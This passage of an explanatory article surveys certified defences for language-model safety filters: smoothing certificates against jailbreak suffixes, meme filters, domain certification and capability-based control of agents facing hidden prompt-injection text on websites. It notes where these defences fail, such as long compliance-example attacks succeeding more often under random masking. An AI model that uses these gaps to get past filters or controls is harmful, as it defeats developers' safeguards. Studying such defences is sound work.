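Chen and colleagues also certified a restricted suffix attack. They left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged, added padding at the end, and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. With β = 0.25 and Llama 3 8B, the average radius was 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for random replacement. These figures count replaced tokens within the noisy region, so they don't mean the filter withstands every six-token suffix. Their own attack used 20 tokens, far more than the certificate covers.

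Raising β to 0.5 increased the radius for masking to 12.35, and raising it to 1 made the radius infinite. At β = 1, the filter classified the request from its first ten tokens alone, so the certificate proved only that text the filter never received couldn't affect the classification.

Because the threshold is so low, an ordinary user's harmless message gets blocked if more than about one in 22,000 of its altered copies is flagged as harmful. The researchers chose the threshold using a set of ordinary questions, none of which produced a flagged copy in 100,000 tries, but they didn't check it on other questions. When they raised the threshold to 10%, the average radius dropped to zero.

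Delattre and colleagues used the same threshold for a filter that classifies text and images together. Their test cases were memes in which the picture and the caption are each harmless but the combination is hateful. Separate certificates for the image and the text wouldn't rule out an attack that changes both. Suppose a majority filter flags 90% of copies, and the certificates limit the loss to 30 percentage points for changes to the image and 30 for changes to the text. Either change alone would leave at least 60% flagged, which is still a majority, but both together could reduce the share to 30%.

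The joint certificate covered 3.07 suffix tokens on average. For changes anywhere in the text, it covered 0.33 tokens on average, compared with 1.02 when only the text could change. These averages come from 100 of the 400 memes, chosen because at least one of the methods could certify them, so the averages overstate what the method would achieve on the full set.

### When two words carry the meaning

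These small radii don't necessarily mean that the proofs are loose. Many harmful requests stop being harmful once two or three words change, and a filter that still flagged them would be wrong. Chen and colleagues went through their 50 requests and estimated how many tokens an attacker could alter, on average, before the harmful meaning might disappear. The answer was 2.12. The certificate of 2.02 for GPT-4o is therefore close to the most that a correct filter could have. (The researchers made the estimate themselves, and nobody repeated it independently.)

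In one test, the average certified radius for Llama 3 8B exceeded this limit, rising to 2.76 tokens when GPT-4o filled in the masked words. But a larger radius isn't always an improvement. GPT-4o could reconstruct a harmful request from its context even after the harmful words were gone, so the filter would also block some prompts that no longer contained a harmful request.

Certificates have more room to improve on long prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 altered tokens, but the certificate for random replacement reached only 6.62. Most of the gap comes from the noise, which treats every token alike and sometimes removes all the important ones. The researchers estimate that no filter could get a certificate above 7.96 tokens with this kind of noise. Noise that left important words in place might do better, but nobody has worked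 out a practical proof for it.

Certificates for ordinary text classification are larger because the evidence is spread over many words. A spam email still looks like spam after most of its words are deleted. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this to certify small classifiers against insertions, deletions and replacements. The method deletes random words. Deletion alone is enough because a text and a version with an extra word can both be reduced to the same remaining words.

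Earlier methods deleted the same share of every text, whereas AdaptDel deletes a larger share of long ones. It deletes 90% of a film review of average length (231 words) and 95% of one twice as long, leaving about 23 words in both cases. A tuned version sets the number of words to keep separately for each range of lengths.

| Task | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with AdaptDel | Certified edits, fixed share | Certified edits, AdaptDel | Certified edits, tuned version |
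|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating businesses from 1 to 5 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 97.9% | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |
| Spam | 98.0% | 97.7% | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |

The last three columns are averages, measured in words. For spam, the tuned version certifies about 12 edits and labels 96.9% of emails correctly, which could be useful to an email provider. For the business ratings, where one word can separate four stars from five, AdaptDel loses 12 percentage points of accuracy and certifies about one edit.

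Huang and colleagues also report that the certificate for the median spam email covers more than 10⁷² texts, because a dozen edits can each fall in hundreds of places and use any word in the vocabulary. Most of these texts are nonsense. If a spammer rewrites the email in different words, the new version falls outside the certificate, and the researchers concede that edit distance only approximates attacks that preserve meaning. A distance limit suits jailbreaks even less well, as described earlier.

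Long attacks in natural language can succeed more often against a model with a randomised defence than against one with no defence. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. Vicuna 7B resisted it on 66% of requests with no defence, 30% with random masking and 16% with random replacement.

### From the filter to the model behind it

A certified filter keeps the model from answering any prompt it blocks, but the certificate offers no protection if the filter lets a harmful request through in its original form, however robust the filter is to changes in other requests. Certifying the model's answers would solve this problem, but it requires turning free text into a fixed decision. Otherwise, two refusals in different words would count as different labels, and hardly any answer would win a vote.

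Seferis and colleagues solve this for models that take an image and a question. They add noise to the image, leave the text unchanged, and have a judge label each response harmful or harmless. Ordinary randomized smoothing then applies to the model and judge together. In another version, the judge groups responses with the same meaning, and the system returns one from the largest group. Neither version covers changes to the text.

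The judge can be wrong, so they correct the vote with a simpler version of the earlier formula for an imperfect judge. If the judge calls a share *q* of responses harmless and makes both kinds of error at the same rate ε, the true share is

(*q* − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

They prove that when *q* is above one half and ε is below one half, the true share is at least *q*, so the correction is optional. But a real judge may make one kind of error more often than the other. For example, a judge might never misjudge a harmless response but call 20% of harmful ones harmless. If it labels 60% of responses harmless, the true share is only 50%. The certificate for the judge's verdict remains valid even though the verdict may be wrong.

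The threshold also limits this method when it is applied to text. A cautious filter can block a prompt when 0.0046% of its copies look harmful, but a developer can't call a model safe when only 0.0046% of its responses are harmless. With a threshold of one half, masking 25% of tokens gives no guarantee even if only one token is altered. Chen and colleagues conclude that useful certificates are more realistic for filters.

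They also consider certifying that the model won't begin its response with "sure", the opening that many automated attacks aim for. Such a certificate wouldn't rule out attacks that get a harmful answer with a different opening.

### Analysing the network directly

As with images, certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about the filter than its vote share. Chen and colleagues suggest adding information such as vote shares on related prompts or a limit on how fast the filter's output can change. The extra information would rule out some of the worst cases but make the calculation harder.

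Bound propagation, which tracks the possible range of every number in a network, uses much more information but copes badly with language models. Replacing a token replaces the whole list of numbers that represents it, so the ranges are wide from the start. An attention layer then compares tokens and gives each one a weight. Suppose two tokens have scores that may each lie anywhere between −2 and 2. The weight on the first is

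exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

where *a* and *b* are the scores. It can be anywhere from 1.8% to 98.2%. A method that tracks only these ranges has lost nearly all information about which token matters, and the next layer starts from there. Proofs of this kind do exist for simpler text classifiers. But Huang and colleagues report that one such method, which works only for convolutional networks, gives much lower accuracy and much smaller guarantees than smoothing.

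### Whether more computing power would help

Smoothing requires many model runs for each prompt. AdaptDel uses 5,000 runs of a small classifier, Delattre and colleagues use 10,000 runs of a larger one, and Chen and colleagues use a million. The meme certificates took about 500 seconds each on a high-end graphics card. A faster variant took 44 seconds, but its certificates covered slightly smaller changes. Certifying all of Chen and colleagues' filters on 50 requests each took two weeks on eight such cards.

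More computing power would make these certificates faster to compute but not much larger. Across three of their filters with masking, Chen and colleagues calculated an average radius of 1.39 tokens with 10,000 copies of each request and 1.64 with 100,000. Using a million copies didn't raise it further.

A deployed filter would also have to run many times on each prompt. If 0.0046% of a prompt's copies look harmful, the filter has to check about 65,000 copies to have a 95% chance of finding one. A company could do that for a few high-stakes decisions, but not for every message to a popular chatbot.

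### Bounding the probability of a forbidden answer

In 2025, Emde and colleagues proposed a different kind of certificate, called domain certification, which covers every possible prompt by limiting what the model can output. The developer trains a second model, the guide, only on permitted material. The guide never receives the user's prompt, and it gives each possible answer *y* a probability *G*(*y*).

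The main model writes an answer, with probability *L*(*y* | *x*) for prompt *x*. The system releases the answer only if this probability is at most *c* times the guide's. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to *T* times, and then the system refuses. For every prompt *x*,

Pr[the system outputs *y*] ≤ *T* × *c* × *G*(*y*)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no attack can raise the limit. Suppose the guide for a cookery assistant gives a particular page of malware a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰. With *c* = 10⁵⁰ and *T* = 5, no prompt can make the assistant output that page with a probability above 5 × 10⁻²⁵⁰, even if it uses role-play, a foreign language or a suffix of any length. The limit doesn't require choosing a distance, and the system needs only a few runs of the main model.

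The limit *c* has to be large because only the main model receives the question. When someone asks about lemon cake, an answer about lemon cake may be quite likely under the main model, but the guide gives that exact wording a tiny probability. If *c* is too small, the system rejects good answers.

A large *c* weakens the guarantee for a whole category of answers. The same malware can be written in a huge number of ways, and the limit on the probability that the assistant produces any of them is *T* × *c* times the total probability the guide assigns to them. With *c* = 10⁵⁰, this limit proves nothing unless that total is far below 10⁻⁵⁰. The certificate can therefore show that one exact text is practically impossible without showing that the assistant will never write malware.

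The method also depends on forbidden answers looking different from permitted ones, so it suits the cookery assistant better than the homework tutor. If the answer to question 4 is "7", any guide trained on mathematics lessons will give it a fairly high probability. A general chatbot has the same problem with chemistry, where ordinary teaching and dangerous instructions use much of the same language.

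### Restricting what an agent can do

For an agent, the worst outcomes usually come from actions, such as sending private files to a stranger. Developers can limit these actions with ordinary software, without proving anything about the model. Delattre and colleagues mention one such design, the capability-based control that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025.

In the assistant that compares cafés for a user, one model receives only the user's request and writes a fixed plan to open three websites, extract the opening hours and the cakes, and show a comparison. Another model reads the websites but can't use tools. A conventional program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against rules. One rule might be that nothing from a website can determine who receives an email.

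Even if hidden text on a café's website then completely fools the model that reads it, the assistant won't send an email, because the plan doesn't include one. This guarantee holds for any text on the page, as long as the program and its rules are correct. Programmers have long experience of checking software of that size.

The design doesn't protect the content of the answer. If the hidden text includes an instruction to praise the lemon cake, the assistant may still praise it in the comparison. The design also makes the assistant less flexible. A user who says "do whatever my landlord's email asks" wants the email to determine the actions, which the rules are meant to prevent. The developer can have the assistant ask for confirmation, but people who see many such requests may approve them without reading them.

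Jailbreaks also remain possible because the design trusts the user's request. A pupil can persuade the homework tutor to give away an answer without using any tools or breaking any rule about where data came from.
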